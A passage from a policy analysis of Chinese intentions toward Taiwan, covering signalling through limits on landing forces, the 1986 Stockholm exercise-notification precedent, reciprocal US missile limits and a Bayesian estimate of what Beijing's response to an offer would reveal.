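| No coast guard patrols or armed drones east of Taiwan | Moderate, because it weakens Beijing's legal claim | Large, because it loses practice for a quarantine | Ship tracking and radar |
| A written statement that Luzon, Okinawa and Japan's main islands are not Chinese | None | None if the claim stops at Taiwan; large if it does not | The text is public, and so is later conduct |

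The Stockholm agreement of 1986 is a good precedent for dealing with the exercises. In it, NATO members, the Soviet Union and its allies, and Europe's neutral states promised to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead. The threshold for amphibious landings was only 3,000 troops. States had to invite observers to bigger exercises and could not refuse inspections on their territory. These rules make it much harder to turn an exercise into an invasion. The agreement did not require anyone to give up weapons, which made it easier to accept.

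To verify limits on mobile piers, inspectors would have to agree on what counts as one, record the existing ones, and photograph the yards that could build more. A rising China could still promise restraint now and build the piers later, which is Yoder's objection to most signals of this kind. Even so, if new piers took two years to build and satellites could see the work, Taiwan would have two years of warning, whatever Beijing had intended when it signed.

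Beijing would be right to ask for something in return. Washington could limit the missile launchers it sends to the Philippines, which Beijing has objected to and could also count from space. It could promise not to build certain sensors near the patrol areas of Chinese missile submarines, though that would be harder to check. If Washington limited its missiles in exchange for limits on Chinese landing forces, each side would be restricting what the other fears most.

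None of the 2026 summits produced such an offer. The closest was a promise of a military memorandum on crisis communication, which would help prevent accidents but would not restrict any forces.

The last row of the table concerns China's aims beyond Taiwan. Promises about landing forces can separate a purely defensive China from one that wants Taiwan, but a limited claimant would refuse them as firmly as an open-ended one. A limited claimant would give up nothing by making a statement about Luzon and Okinawa, so a refusal would be a reason to worry about what comes after Taiwan. However, China could easily break such a statement, as Hitler broke his promise about the Sudetenland.

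An analyst can estimate what she would learn from making Beijing a serious offer on landing forces. She might assume that the probability of Beijing accepting is 0.5 if it is purely defensive, since even a frightened state might distrust inspectors, and 0.05 if it wants Taiwan. She starts with a 76 per cent probability that it wants Taiwan. A refusal raises this only to 86 per cent, because a defensive Beijing would also refuse half the time. An acceptance lowers it to 24 per cent. Given the losses assumed earlier, a refusal takes her just past the 83 per cent at which arming alone becomes the better policy. After an acceptance, arming with assurances would still be the best choice, and she could offer larger assurances.
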